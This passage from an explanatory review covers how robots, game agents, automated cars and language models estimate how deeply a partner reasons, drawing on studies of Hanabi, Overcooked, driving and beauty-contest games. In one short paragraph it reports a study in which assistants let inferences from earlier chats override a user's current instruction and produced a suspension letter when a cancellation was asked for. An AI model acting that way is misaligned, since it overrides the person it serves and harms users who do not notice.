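As the ranking predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot with people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant. The pedagogic robot was built for these people, yet its assumption that they would teach did not improve its results. It did beat the literal robot in simulations where people followed the pedagogic model exactly.

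One reason is that many of the teachers didn't behave as the pedagogic model assumes. It described only 70.0% of them better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mix, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pedagogic robot would still have been ahead at 90%, so real people must also have departed from the model in ways nobody has identified, which lowered the pedagogic robot's accuracy more than the literal robot's.

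### Better predictions, worse inferences

Giving the pedagogic robot a more accurate model of people did not improve its guesses about the rules. This model, in which each action is sometimes literal and sometimes pedagogic, fitted the teachers' behaviour far better than either pure model.

Milli and Dragan prove that a model can predict what people do more accurately and still be worse for inferring what they want. Their proof uses abstract symbols, but we can put it in a kitchen. Of nine people, three want tea and six want coffee. Two of the tea drinkers reach for the teapot and one fills the kettle. Two of the coffee drinkers fill the kettle and four grind beans. Two models agree about tea drinkers but not about coffee drinkers:

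| | Coffee drinkers who fill the kettle | Coffee drinkers who grind beans |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model A | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model B | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model A is exactly right, and it makes the nine observed actions four times as probable as model B does. Now a robot that starts with even odds sees someone fill the kettle. With model A it still has even odds, since a third of each group does this. With model B it puts the probability of coffee at two thirds, which is the true share among the three people who filled the kettle. The probability given to those three people's real goals is (1/2)³ = 0.125 with model A and 1/3 × (2/3)² = 0.148 with model B. (The published proof has one factor of 2/3 too many, which would reverse the result.)

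Model B does better because its error happens to offset an error in the robot's starting odds, which are even although twice as many people want coffee. With the right odds, model A would score 0.148 and model B 0.128. A designer should therefore check the starting odds as well as the model of behaviour, and judge the two together by how often the robot identifies the right goal.

### Coordinating without an agreed convention

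Two partners can also want the same thing, reason well and still fail because they use different conventions. Fisac and colleagues imagine a person who presses a red or blue button to ask for a red or blue object. Matching the colours seems natural, but the opposite code works just as well if both partners use it.

AI agents that train only with copies of themselves often develop arbitrary codes of this kind. In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and have to build five stacks in order, with a limited number of hints to each other. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned to hint "red" or "yellow" to tell a partner that her newest card was playable, a code no person would guess.

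Level-by-level training is one way to avoid such codes. If level-0 plays random legal moves, its moves carry no hidden message, so level-1 can rely only on what the hints literally state about the cards. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) reports that early attempts at this failed. Cui, Hu and colleagues made it work in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) by training all five levels at the same time. They tested the agents with partners from separate training runs and with a program that imitated the moves in about 209,000 games between people.

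| Training method | With agents from other runs | With the imitation of people |
|---|---|---|
| Level-5, levels trained one after another | 17.2 | 13.0 |
| Level-5, levels trained together | 22.1 | 15.9 |
| Level-5 of a cognitive hierarchy, levels trained together | 21.4 | 14.6 |
| Best reply to the whole range of levels | 23.3 | 16.6 |

When the levels train one after another, each agent adapts to the quirks of one partner that has finished training. A level-5 agent trained this way lost all its lives in 0.4% of games with its own level-4 partner, but in about 20% of games with level-4 agents from other training runs. When the levels train together, the partner keeps changing, so an agent gains less by adapting to its quirks.

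When the agents played with a model trained to imitate people, scores rose at every level, from 3.7 at level-1 to 15.9 at level-5. A level-1 agent can barely play because it has only played with a random partner, so agents at higher levels are learning the game itself as well as how to reason about a partner. The rising scores therefore don't mean that people reason five steps deep in Hanabi. Cui and colleagues stopped at level-5, so we don't know where the gains would end, and they didn't test the agents with real people.

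Carroll and colleagues used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and deliver as many soups as they can. They trained a program to imitate human players from recorded games between people, then trained an agent to reply to that program as well as it could. This method, a single best reply to a prediction, also works in competition. Sixty people each played with one of three agents in five kitchens. In three kitchens, the agent trained on human data scored higher than the other two agents, which had trained only with AI partners. In the remaining two kitchens, it scored about as high as the better of them.

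An agent trained only with itself used one of two pots and waited there while its partner filled the other. In another kitchen, such agents kept colliding with people until the people gave way. Training with human data helped less with real people than in simulation, probably because people learned to work around the inflexible self-trained agents. It also helped less in kitchens where the model of people imitated them poorly.

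### Assistants in 2025 and 2026

In *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), an assistant helps a player build a house in Minecraft without knowing what the house should look like. There are more than 10^400 possible houses, whereas earlier studies of cooperative goal inference had fewer than 20 possible goals. The assistant approximates a best response to a model of human players. In this model, players act on the state of the building and the goal, without tracking what the assistant has understood, so the assistant doesn't need a partner who deliberately teaches it the goal.

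In simulation, the assistant cut the player's actions from 200 to 158, while the share of the house they finished rose from 71% to 80%. Real players also needed fewer actions with its help. The assistant could also act on corrections. When a player removed one block from a wall that was too high, it removed the rest of the row. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way but haven't yet done so.

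Language models tend to read a good deal into what people tell them. In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 building instructions that sometimes left out a colour or a number. The natural guess is that the new blocks should match the last ones. Guessing this way resembles a pedagogic robot's inference, because it assumes that the speaker left out only what the listener could fill in. Each model worked with two simulated speakers, Pia and Lisa, who each gave 12 incomplete instructions. The natural guess was always right with Pia but wrong 8 times out of 12 with Lisa. Although the models were told the correct answer after every attempt, they made the natural guess with Lisa in 70% to 92% of cases.

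In a second experiment, the models could ask a question before building. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and asking a question lost 5. If the natural guess is right with probability p, acting on it earns 10p − 10(1 − p) points on average, while asking and then building correctly earns 5. Guessing is better only if p is above 75%. An assistant that knew both speakers would therefore never question Pia and would question Lisa all 12 times.

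| | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

None of the models came close to that pattern. In a related experiment, the people who asked any questions did so on 37% of instructions with Lisa and 28% with Pia, even though nobody answered their questions.

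With these point values, a designer who can't tell the speakers apart should prefer the assistant that always asks. It would earn 120 points on the 24 incomplete instructions, compared with 80 for one that always makes the natural guess. This agrees with Milli and Dragan's advice, but if each question deducted 7 points instead of 5, always guessing would be slightly better.

Telling a model how deeply to interpret its partner's messages has had little effect. In *Flout at Your Own Risk*, VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2026) had three language models describe different sides of a toy-brick structure to a fourth, the builder. The researchers told the builder either to take messages at face value or to consider how informative, relevant and clear each one was. The second instruction raised progress from 5.8 to 8.7 percentage points when GPT-4.1-mini played every role and the builder could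 try out moves in advance, but this result was on the edge of statistical significance. Neither instruction made a significant difference when GPT-5.4-mini gave the descriptions. VanderHoeven and colleagues suggest that the newer model already wrote messages that a literal reader could follow.

A purely literal assistant isn't always a safe default, though. In simulations of language learning, *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (2024) found that learners who took everything literally struggled with speakers who left things implicit, while learners who modelled the speaker did much better.

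An assistant that reads too much into a person can harm her without her noticing. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, studied assistants that let what they had inferred about a user from earlier chats override her current instruction. In an experiment with 360 people, some asked for a letter cancelling an arrangement but received one suspending it. Of these, 75.0% sent the letter, including 11 who said afterwards that they had wanted to cancel. When the assistant resisted openly, fewer people finished the task, but those who did sent the letter they had asked for.

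## Estimating the other side's depth during the interaction

Even if a designer knows what share of people reason at each level, the AI can learn a particular person's level only from what that person does. It starts with several hypotheses about that level, works out what each one predicts the person will do, and shifts its belief towards those whose predictions come true.

### Updating a belief about one driver

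Suppose an automated car keeps meeting the same driver at a narrow bridge, where one of them has to let the other cross first. If she is level-1, she yields with probability 0.8. If she is level-2, she yields with probability 0.3. The car has no reason to favour either hypothesis, so it gives each a probability of 0.5. She yields. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she is level-1 is now

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.73

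At the next meeting the car starts from 0.73, and if she yields again, the probability rises to 0.88.

Longer sequences are easier to follow as odds. Each yield multiplies the odds of level-1 against level-2 by 0.8 ÷ 0.3, or 2.67, and each refusal multiplies them by 0.2 ÷ 0.7, or 0.29. A refusal therefore outweighs a yield, so after one of each the probability of level-1 is 0.43. That probability passes 99% only after five yields in a row, and few pairs of drivers meet that often.

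With so little evidence, the starting belief matters a lot. If only a fifth of drivers were level-1, two yields would raise the probability to 0.64 instead of 0.88. *Dynamic Game-Theoretical Decision-Making Framework for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction with Human Bounded Rationality* (2024) applies this kind of updating to a car and a pedestrian and takes the starting belief partly from earlier experiments on how people behave around vehicles.

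The car also has to decide how to act on its belief. Suppose crossing first is worth the risk only if the driver is at least 70% likely to yield. After one yield, the probability of another is 0.73 × 0.8 + 0.27 × 0.3 = 0.66, so the car should wait. After two yields, the probability is 0.74, and it can go. If the car treated the more likely level as certain, it would use 0.8 after the first yield and go too early. If the threshold were 90%, estimating the driver's level would not help, because even a level-1 driver yields only 80% of the time and the car should wait regardless.

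### Automated cars that estimate a driver's level

Engineers have used models of drivers at different reasoning levels both to test automated cars and to drive them. For testing, *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Driver and Vehicle Interactions for Verification and Validation* (Li, Oyler and colleagues, 2016) simulated a three-lane highway with drivers at levels 0 to 2, each of whom kept the same level throughout. Later systems run such models in the car to estimate which level fits a driver it encounters.

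These later systems usually define a level-0 driver as one who treats every other vehicle as a stationary obstacle, so she drives on without expecting anyone to pull out in front of her. A level-1 driver expects others to drive on and holds back, and a level-2 driver expects others to hold back and pushes ahead. Level-1 drivers are therefore cautious and level-2 drivers aggressive, but this would be reversed if level-0 drivers were defined as stopping for everyone.

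*Decision making in dynamic and interactive environments based on cognitive hierarchy theory* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2019) gives each of the two levels a probability of 0.5 at the start and applies Bayes' rule after every step. The car uses predictive control, which means it plans three seconds ahead, carries out the first second, observes the result and plans again. It averages the expected reward over both levels, weighted by their current probabilities, and considers only plans that keep a safe distance with a probability of at least 99%. It therefore rejects a plan that is safe only with a cautious driver until the estimated probability that the driver is cautious is very high.

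Li and colleagues simulated an intersection, an overtaking manoeuvre and a motorway merge. At the intersection and the merge, the car went ahead of level-1 drivers and behind level-2 drivers. When overtaking, it spent longer in the passing lane if the other driver was level-2. The paper reports no collision rates or average times. The simulated drivers also followed exactly the two models the car was choosing between, which is the easiest case for an estimator.

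*Adaptive Game-Theoretic Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicle Control at Roundabouts* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2018) also tested its car with people. Seven people each used a keyboard to drive a simulated car through a roundabout ten times. In 88.6% of these 70 runs, both cars got through without a collision, a deadlock or a departure from their lanes. The figure was 93.4% in 1,000 runs with simulated drivers, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The people were in no danger, so they may have driven more aggressively than they would on a road. The paper reports no results for a car that didn't adapt, so we can't tell how much estimating the other driver's depth helped.

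Their car uses a simpler update than Bayes' rule:

new belief in level-2 = 0.4 × old belief + 0.6 × (1 if the latest action looked like level-2, 0 if it looked like level-1)

The car then acts on whichever level has more than half the probability. One action that looks like level-2 raises the probability of level-2 to at least 0.6, and one that looks like level-1 lowers it to 0.4 or less. With these settings, the car in effect follows the latest informative action and ignores everything before it. That helps when a driver changes her mind. One person sped towards the roundabout, noticed how close the automated car was and slowed down. The car had started to give way, but it revised its estimate and went first. However, a single odd action can mislead the car.

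### Noisy drivers and deliberate probing

A driver may refuse to yield because she is aggressive, or because she is cautious but wasn't paying attention. *Game Theoretic Decision Making by Actively Learning Human Intentions* (Dai, Bae and Isele, 2023) therefore has the car estimate each driver's precision (λ) together with her level. When the car compares plans, it also adds a bonus for actions that should reduce its uncertainty about the other driver. For example, it can move half a metre towards the lane it wants and see whether she makes room.

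When the car faced one simulated driver, who was either level-1 or level-2, it assigned more than half the probability to the correct level in 85% to 87.5% of runs with the bonus and in about 81% without it. Guessing would have been right half the time.

Dai and colleagues then had the car change lanes before it reached a stopped vehicle. They programmed the other cars not to follow any level. For comparison, they used a planner that predicts other cars' paths with a neural network and in practice often waits for everyone to pass. The collisions and timeouts below are totals across tests with one, two and six other cars, with 50 runs of each.

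| | Estimates levels, with bonus | Estimates levels, no bonus | Comparison planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to merge, one other car | 5.5 s | 7.0 s | 20.1 s |
| Time to merge, six other cars | 10.2 s | 12.6 s | 31.5 s |
| Collisions in 150 runs | 7 | 15 | 3 |
| Timeouts in 150 runs | 4 | 11 | 8 |

The bonus made merging faster and probably safer. Compared with the cautious planner, the car with the bonus saved about 18 seconds per merge but had four more collisions. That difference in collisions could be chance. If it is real, it amounts to one extra collision for every eleven minutes saved, which would be unacceptable on a road. Dai and colleagues suggest adding a minimum probability of safety to the planner, as Li and colleagues did with their 99% rule.

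### Changing levels without a belief, and not estimating at all

Keeping a separate belief about every driver becomes expensive in heavy traffic. Köprülü and Yıldız (2021), in *Act to Reason*, avoid this with a simulated driver that chooses afresh every half second whether to act as level 1, 2 or 3, using only what it can see at that moment. They compared it with drivers of fixed level in a simulated motorway merge:

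| Share of runs with a collision | Traffic one level below the driver | Traffic at the driver's own level | Mixed traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level-1 driver | 1.5% | 20.7% | 37.1% |
| Level-2 driver | 2.3% | 6.9% | 3.9% |
| Level-3 driver | 2.8% | 4.7% | 6.1% |
| Driver that changes level | – | – | 1.5% |

Every fixed-level driver did best in the traffic it had trained in, where everyone else was one level below it. The driver that changes level had trained in mixed traffic, so its low collision rate there may be due as much to that training as to changing levels. A fairer comparison would be with a driver that trained in the same mixed traffic but chose ordinary driving actions directly.

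*ReWAM* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds level-k reasoning into a neural network that predicts how a traffic scene will develop, and it gives every road user the same number of levels rather than estimating each one's depth. At each level, the network revises the planned path of the automated car and the predicted paths of up to ten other road users, given everyone's paths at the level below. On NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives, the system scored 90.03 out of 100 with one level, 90.48 with two and 90.64 with four, and a fifth level added nothing. Its lead over the model it was built from was largest, at 4.6 points, in the 5% of scenes with the most intense interaction. The recordings can't show how drivers would have responded to the automated car, and the paper doesn't compare a fixed depth with one that the car estimates for each driver.

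### Why partners one order apart succeed

Whether cooperating partners succeed at all can depend on how well they estimate each other's depth. Mu and colleagues had language-model agents of theory-of-mind orders 0, 1 and 2 play a 15-round game in which two agents each pick A or B without communicating. In each round, both get 5 points if they pick different options and nothing if they pick the same one, so the highest possible score is 75. In the simplest version, each agent sees only what its partner chose in the previous round. Every game starts after a failure, so suppose both have just picked A.

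- An order-0 agent expects its partner to stay with A, so it switches to B.
- An order-1 agent expects an order-0 partner to switch to B, so it stays with A.
- An order-2 agent expects an order-1 partner to stay with A, so it switches to B.

Agents of even order switch and agents of odd order stay. If one agent switches and the other stays, they succeed immediately and neither then has a reason to change, so all pairs one order apart scored 75. Two agents that both switch alternate between A–A and B–B, and two that both stay remain at A–A, so all pairs of equal order or two orders apart scored 0. Picking at random would have earned 37.5 on average.

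Being one order apart helps in this game because one order is then odd and the other even. By the same logic, an order-0 agent should do well with an order-3 partner, although Mu and colleagues did not test orders above 2.

The difference was slightly smaller when the agents could see how often their partner had chosen each option so far. Pairs one order apart still scored 75, and the others scored between 0 and 22. In two tasks where agents had to get past each other on a small grid within 30 steps, pairs one order apart needed 6 to 8 steps on average and the others needed 23 to 30. In a version of Overcooked with a limit of 100 steps, pairs one order apart averaged 44 to 51 steps and the others averaged 84 to 100.

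No people took part in these tests. The agents all ran on the same language model, Llama 3.3 70B, with instructions that fixed how they reasoned. The results are good evidence of how the orders interact, but not of how well such an agent would coordinate with a person, whose choices are noisier and may not follow any of these orders.

### An agent that adapts to its partner's order

Mu and colleagues also built an agent that estimates its partner's order. In each round it goes through four steps:

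1. It predicts what a partner of order 0, 1 or 2 would do next, which gives three predictions.
2. It picks one of the predictions, based on how often each order has been right so far.
3. It chooses the action that goes best with the predicted one.
4. It observes what the partner actually did and charges one error to every order that predicted something else.

They tried two rules for the second step. Follow-the-Leader uses the order with the fewest errors. Hedge starts every order at a weight of 1 and multiplies an order's weight by e^(−1), or about 0.37, after each of its errors. It then picks an order at random, with probability proportional to its weight.

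Suppose a Hedge agent meets an order-1 partner after both have picked A. Orders 0 and 2 predict that the partner will switch to B, and order 1 predicts that it will stay with A. The partner stays, so the weights for orders 0, 1 and 2 are now 0.37, 1 and 0.37. The agent draws each order in proportion to its weight, which gives it a 58% chance of drawing order 1.

| Chance of drawing | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 |
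|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After one round | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| After a second failed round | 11% | 79% | 11% |

The agent fails in the first round if it draws order 0 or 2, which happens two thirds of the time. If it fails, it has a 42% chance of failing again, then 21%, and so on. That adds up to about one failed round per game, or 5 lost points. Mu and colleagues report an average score of 70. Once the agent and its partner succeed, all three orders predict that the partner will repeat its choice, so the weights stop changing.

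Hedge is closely related to the calculation for the driver at the bridge. In a two-action game, it gives the same result as Bayes' rule for a partner who does what their order predicts 73% of the time, because 0.73 is about e times 0.27.

The adaptive agents earned these average scores in the version where each agent sees only the previous round:

| Partner | Follow-the-Leader | Hedge |
|---|---|---|
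| Order 0 | 75 | 73 |
| Order 1 | 70 | 70 |
| Order 2 | 75 | 73 |
| Another agent with the same rule | 0 | 68 |

Follow-the-Leader is slightly better with partners of fixed order because it never draws an unlikely order. But two Follow-the-Leader agents paired with each other never score a point. At the start, all orders are tied, and both agents break the tie the same way. The scores in the table suggest that they choose order 0. Each then expects the other to switch, so both stay. Order 1 now has the fewest errors, so each expects the other to stay, and both switch. Every order has now made one error, so the orders are tied again and the cycle repeats.

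A better estimate of the partner's order would not solve this. Two identical agents that see the same things and never randomize will always make the same choice, and this game rewards different choices. Two Hedge agents avoid the problem because their random draws eventually differ. Follow-the-Leader pairs also did worse in the grid tasks, where they needed 21 and 27 steps on average, compared with 8 and 9 for Hedge pairs. In Overcooked, both pairs needed about 51 steps.

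An operator that controls both AIs can also let only one of them adapt. In the table, Follow-the-Leader scores at least 70 with any partner of fixed order.

Matching orders mattered less when Mu and colleagues added a third option, C. Agents still scored by picking different options, so two of the three options worked against any choice by the partner, and picking at random would have scored 50 on average. Pairs of orders 0 and 1 scored about 74. Pairs of orders 1 and 2 scored only 46.5 or 61, depending on which agent took which role, while the pairs that should have failed scored between 40.5 and 66. Mu and colleagues also made the language model's output more random, so we can't tell which change weakened the pattern. They didn't test the adaptive agent in this version, but it would have less to gain where several replies work or partners are erratic.

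### When the estimate goes wrong

Much of what a partner does gives no evidence of their level. In Tian and colleagues' driving model, cautious and aggressive drivers act alike when the two cars are far apart, so the car updates its belief about the other driver only when the two types would act differently. In two Overcooked games that Mu and colleagues describe, the first informative moment came at step 5, when both agents headed for the pot. The order-0 partner moved into the contested space, while the order-1 partner waited. If a typical encounter contains only one or two such moments, a designer will gain more from a good starting belief than from a better update rule.

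Measuring more often doesn't solve the problem. A car that checks ten times during one approach, and counts each check as a separate yield, would put the odds that the driver is level-1 at about 18,000 to 1. The driver has made only one decision, so the correct odds are 2.67 to 1.

Sometimes two levels act alike throughout an interaction. Tian and colleagues left level-0 out of their estimate because their level-0 and level-2 drivers both behave aggressively, and orders 0 and 2 are just as hard to tell apart in the two-option game. The AI can still predict the next action by adding the two levels' probabilities together, but it may make mistakes if it carries its estimate into a situation where the two levels would act differently. Georganas and colleagues found that people's levels rarely carry over from one kind of game to another, which is a further reason not to reuse the estimate in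 this way.

A third difficulty is that the partner's level may change. Li and colleagues and Dai and colleagues both assume that a driver's level stays the same throughout an encounter, so old evidence counts as much as new evidence. If the driver at the bridge has yielded ten times and then turns aggressive, she must refuse eight times before the car's estimate favors level-2. If the designer instead assumes a small chance, say 5%, that her level has changed before each meeting, two refusals are enough. Assuming a higher chance lets the car detect a real change sooner but also makes it easier to mislead, like the roundabout car that followed the latest action.

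The partner may also be estimating the AI's level. The 2025 survey *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* describes a roundabout model in which each vehicle keeps a belief about the other's level. Each side is then estimating a level that changes in response to its own behaviour, and both can keep adjusting without settling, as the two Follow-the-Leader agents did.

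The partner may not fit any of the levels. Yaldiz and Yildiz (2022), in *Modeling Human Driver Interactions Using an Infinite Policy Space Through Gaussian Processes*, compared the levels with recorded traffic on a US highway. On average, one of the levels from 0 to 3 matched a driver's choices in only 35% of the situations they tested. Allowing levels in between, such as 1.3, raised this to 80%. But whole-number levels matched 73% when the model had a finer description of the surrounding traffic, so much of the misfit came from the coarse description rather than the levels. They also chose the best in-between level for each driver and situation after seeing what the driver had done, so the 80% reflects the model's flexibility rather than its predictive accuracy.

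An AI that considers only a few hypotheses can become very confident in a wrong one. Suppose the driver at the bridge follows neither model and yields 65% of the time. After she yields in 13 of 20 meetings, the car assigns a 98% probability to her being level-1 and predicts a 79% chance that she will yield next time. More evidence makes the car even more confident that she is level-1, because the probabilities of the two models must add up to 1 and level-1 fits her behavior better than the other model does.

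A partial remedy is to add a third hypothesis for people who fit no level, such as a driver who yields half the time. If all three hypotheses start out equally likely, the same 20 meetings put the probability of the new one at 57%, level-1 at 42% and level-2 at about 1%. The car then predicts a 62% chance that she will yield, which is close to the truth. When the probability of the new hypothesis keeps rising, the car should stop relying on levels and predict from how often she has actually yielded.

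## How deeply language models reason when left to themselves

A designer can build an AI on a language model without specifying how deeply it should reason. The depth then depends heavily on the game. In the beauty contest, recent models usually guess lower than people do. In the 11–20 game, most models researchers have tested reason through fewer steps than people do. The depth also changes with the model's generation, the wording of the prompt and the prompt's description of the other players.

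### Sixteen beauty contests

Alekseenko and colleagues took 16 versions of the beauty contest from five earlier studies with people and gave them to five models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Each model played each version 50 times, each time in a new conversation and without feedback, for a total of 4,000 guesses. The versions differed in the fraction p, the number of players and the description of the opponents.

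The prompt also told the model that it belonged to the same group as its opponents and had the same skills, knowledge, intelligence and education. A model that guesses 22 against undergraduates may therefore be predicting what undergraduates will guess or playing the part of one. Because the answers don't show which, these averages don't quite measure how the models reason by default.

The table compares the models' average guesses with those of people in the four large-group contests where the human average is known. The winning number is p times that average.

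| | Nagel's players, p = 1/2 | Nagel's players, p = 2/3 | Economics students, p = 2/3 | Conference audience, p = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's average | 27.05 | 36.73 | 29.31 | 18.98 |
| Winning number | 13.5 | 24.5 | 19.5 | 12.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.72 | 16.22 | 20.56 | 15.34 |
| GPT-4o | 20.42 | 22.01 | 26.10 | 20.52 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.58 | 22.24 | 23.74 | 21.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.17 | 14.86 | 23.32 | 7.38 |
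| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.00 | 2.80 | 15.94 | 0.72 |

### Are the models too clever to win?

Three of the four researchers work at HSE University in Russia, which summarized the study in a press release, *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*. According to the release, models often play "too smart" and lose because they overestimate how logical people are, but the study compares average guesses and doesn't count wins or losses.

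Each model's guess should be compared with the winning number rather than the human average, because the winning number is itself below that average. A guess below the winning number implies that people would guess lower than they did, and a guess above it implies the opposite. Of the 20 model averages in the table, 11 are too low and 9 are too high. Against the economics students, every model except Llama guessed too high, so if anything these models underestimated how deeply the students reasoned.

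In 16 of the 20 cases, the model's average guess was closer to the winning number than the human average was. In Nagel's p = 2/3 contest, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini missed the winning number by less than 3 points, while the human average missed it by 12. The models might still have lost, because only the closest guess in the group wins.

Llama fits the press release much better. In the same contest it missed by almost 22 points, nearly as much as a player who writes 0. Alekseenko and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the written explanations, and 487 of Llama's 800 either followed the reasoning to 0 or cited the equilibrium. Only 16 of Claude's did, and most of Claude's took more than one step and then stopped.

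The evidence that models overestimate how rational people are is stronger for decisions that involve no opponent. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* compares GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, two Llama 3 models and Claude 3 Opus with a large set of human decisions. When the models simulated or predicted people's choices, their answers were closer to expected value theory, in which a person always picks the option with the highest average payoff, than to what people did. People also tend to assume others are more rational than they are when interpreting their behaviour, and the models' interpretations correlated highly with people's. These results give a designer reason to distrust a model's unaided forecast of people's choices, but they don't establish how many steps of reasoning a model expects from an opponent.

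The models' clearest mistake in the beauty contest was to miss that choosing 0 never loses with two players. None of the 500 explanations from the two-player versions mentioned this. Against economics students, Claude averaged 21.70 with one opponent and 20.56 with seventeen, and the other models' averages also changed little.

### What the models are told about their opponents

All five models lowered their guesses when the prompt described more capable opponents. One pair of prompts described opponents by their scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short quiz in which the obvious answer to each question is wrong. At p = 2/3, Claude averaged 27.88 against low scorers and 8.48 against high scorers. Gemini averaged 24.92 and 0.38, and GPT-4o mini averaged 23.86 and 19.38. The models also guessed higher against angry opponents than against calm ones. This is the right direction, because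 anger had made people reason less well in the original experiment.

The size of the adjustment was less reliable. The winning number is 6.9 lower for the conference audience than for the economics students. Claude's average fell by 5.2 and GPT-4o's by 5.6, both close to that, but GPT-4o mini's fell by only 2.2, and Gemini's and Llama's fell by more than 15. Gemini and Llama made too little allowance for how far above 0 the choices of real experts at a conference still are.

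Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, varied the opponents in another way. In October 2025, 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google played the p = 2/3 contest 50 times each against humans, against other AI models and against "AI models like you". The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning before the number. These are the median guesses of seven of the models:

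| | Against humans | Against other AIs | Against AIs "like you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 15 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 9 | 7.5 |
| o3 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 21.8 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 28 models, 21 guessed clearly lower against AIs than against humans, and 12 of those had a median guess of 0 against AIs. Against humans, the typical guess among the 21 was 20, which is a good guess because it is close to the winning number for the economics students and 4.5 below the one for Nagel's players. Models that can reason to 0 evidently don't do so when told they are playing people.

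Kim calls this adjustment self-awareness and concludes that models rank themselves above other AIs, and other AIs above humans. The gap between other AIs and humans is large and mostly accurate, since people do guess well above 0. The gap between the models themselves and other AIs is small, about one point on average, and has a simpler explanation. If everyone in a group reasons alike, they all write the same number, and only 0 equals two thirds of itself. The words "like you" suggest this argument, and a model can follow it without knowing anything about itself.

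Guessing 0 can also lose against AIs. If all 28 models entered one contest and each submitted the average of its guesses against other AIs, the group average would be 8.6 and the winning number 5.8. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which averaged 5.25, would win. The models that guessed 0 would lose because GPT-3.5 Turbo and a few other old models would pull the average up. If only the 12 models with a median guess of 0 took part, the winning number would be about 1.

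For a designer, telling the model whether it faces people or AIs can matter more than choosing between two recent models. GPT-5 misses the winning number in Nagel's contest by about 3 points when it is told that the other players are people, and by more than 24 when it treats them as AIs.

### Older models and reasoning models

Earlier models reasoned less deeply. Lu (2025), in *Game-theory behaviour of large language models*, analysed 150 beauty contests between models from 2023 or earlier, with p = 2/3 and an upper limit drawn at random up to 1,000. Rescaled to 0 to 100, the average guess was 50.0 for Google's PaLM, 47.7 for Claude 1, 41.6 for Claude 2, 41.1 for GPT-4 and 38.9 for GPT-3.5. If level-0 is the middle of the range, these models took between zero and one step of reasoning. Lu notes that the upper limit could itself be the starting point, in which case the same guesses amount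 to between 1 and 2.5 steps.

Alekseenko and colleagues also ran Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Larger models generally guessed lower in Nagel's p = 2/3 contest, although the 8-billion model guessed higher than the 3-billion one. The average guess was 53.0 for the smallest model, 34.1 for the 70-billion model and 17.7 for the largest.

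Kader and Lee looked for a large increase in strategic depth from standard models to reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem at length before answering. They collected 100 answers from each language model and estimated τ, the average number of reasoning steps in the cognitive hierarchy model. The beauty contests had 11 players, and the guessing games were the 16 that Costa-Gomes and Crawford had used.

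| Estimated τ | Beauty contest, p = 2/3 | Beauty contest, p = 4/3 | Guessing games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0 | – |
| GPT-4 | 2.39 | 0 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.87 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 2.46 | 0 | 1.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (reasoning) | 4.00 | 0 | 1.94 |
| OpenAI o1 (reasoning) | 4.42 | 0.95 | 2.84 |
| People | 0 | 0.36 | 1.78 |

The reasoning models generally reasoned more deeply, and o1 reasoned most deeply in all three columns. Gemini 1.5 and GPT-4 have no entry for the guessing games because they almost always failed a preliminary question about the best reply to a known guess. Their limit was ability, since a model that can't work out one best reply can't move past the lowest level of reasoning, whatever it believes about its opponent.

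The size of the gap between models and people is much less certain than the ranking. The τ estimate of 0 for people in the standard contest comes from Nagel's data, but matching the average guess in the same contest gives a τ of 1.1. Kader and Lee's margin of error runs from 0 to 1.09 for people and from 0 to 4.23 for Claude Sonnet 4.

A high τ also isn't a fixed property of the model. In Kim's experiment, o1's median guess against humans was 21, about what a level-2 player would guess, but it always guessed 0 against AIs. GPT-4's results varied between studies. It took less than one step in Lu's contests and 2.39 in Kader and Lee's, and its median guess against humans in Kim's was 14.9, about level 3. OpenAI offered several versions of GPT-4 under that name, which may explain some of the variation, but the studies also differed in the prompt, the range of numbers and the opponents.

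### The same model with other words or other rules

Alekseenko and colleagues checked the effect of wording directly. They rewrote their prompt once with synonyms and once as a television show in which contestants put stones into a pot. The rules stayed the same. These are the averages for Nagel's p = 2/3 contest:

| | Original | Synonyms | Television show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.2 | 17.0 | 17.0 |
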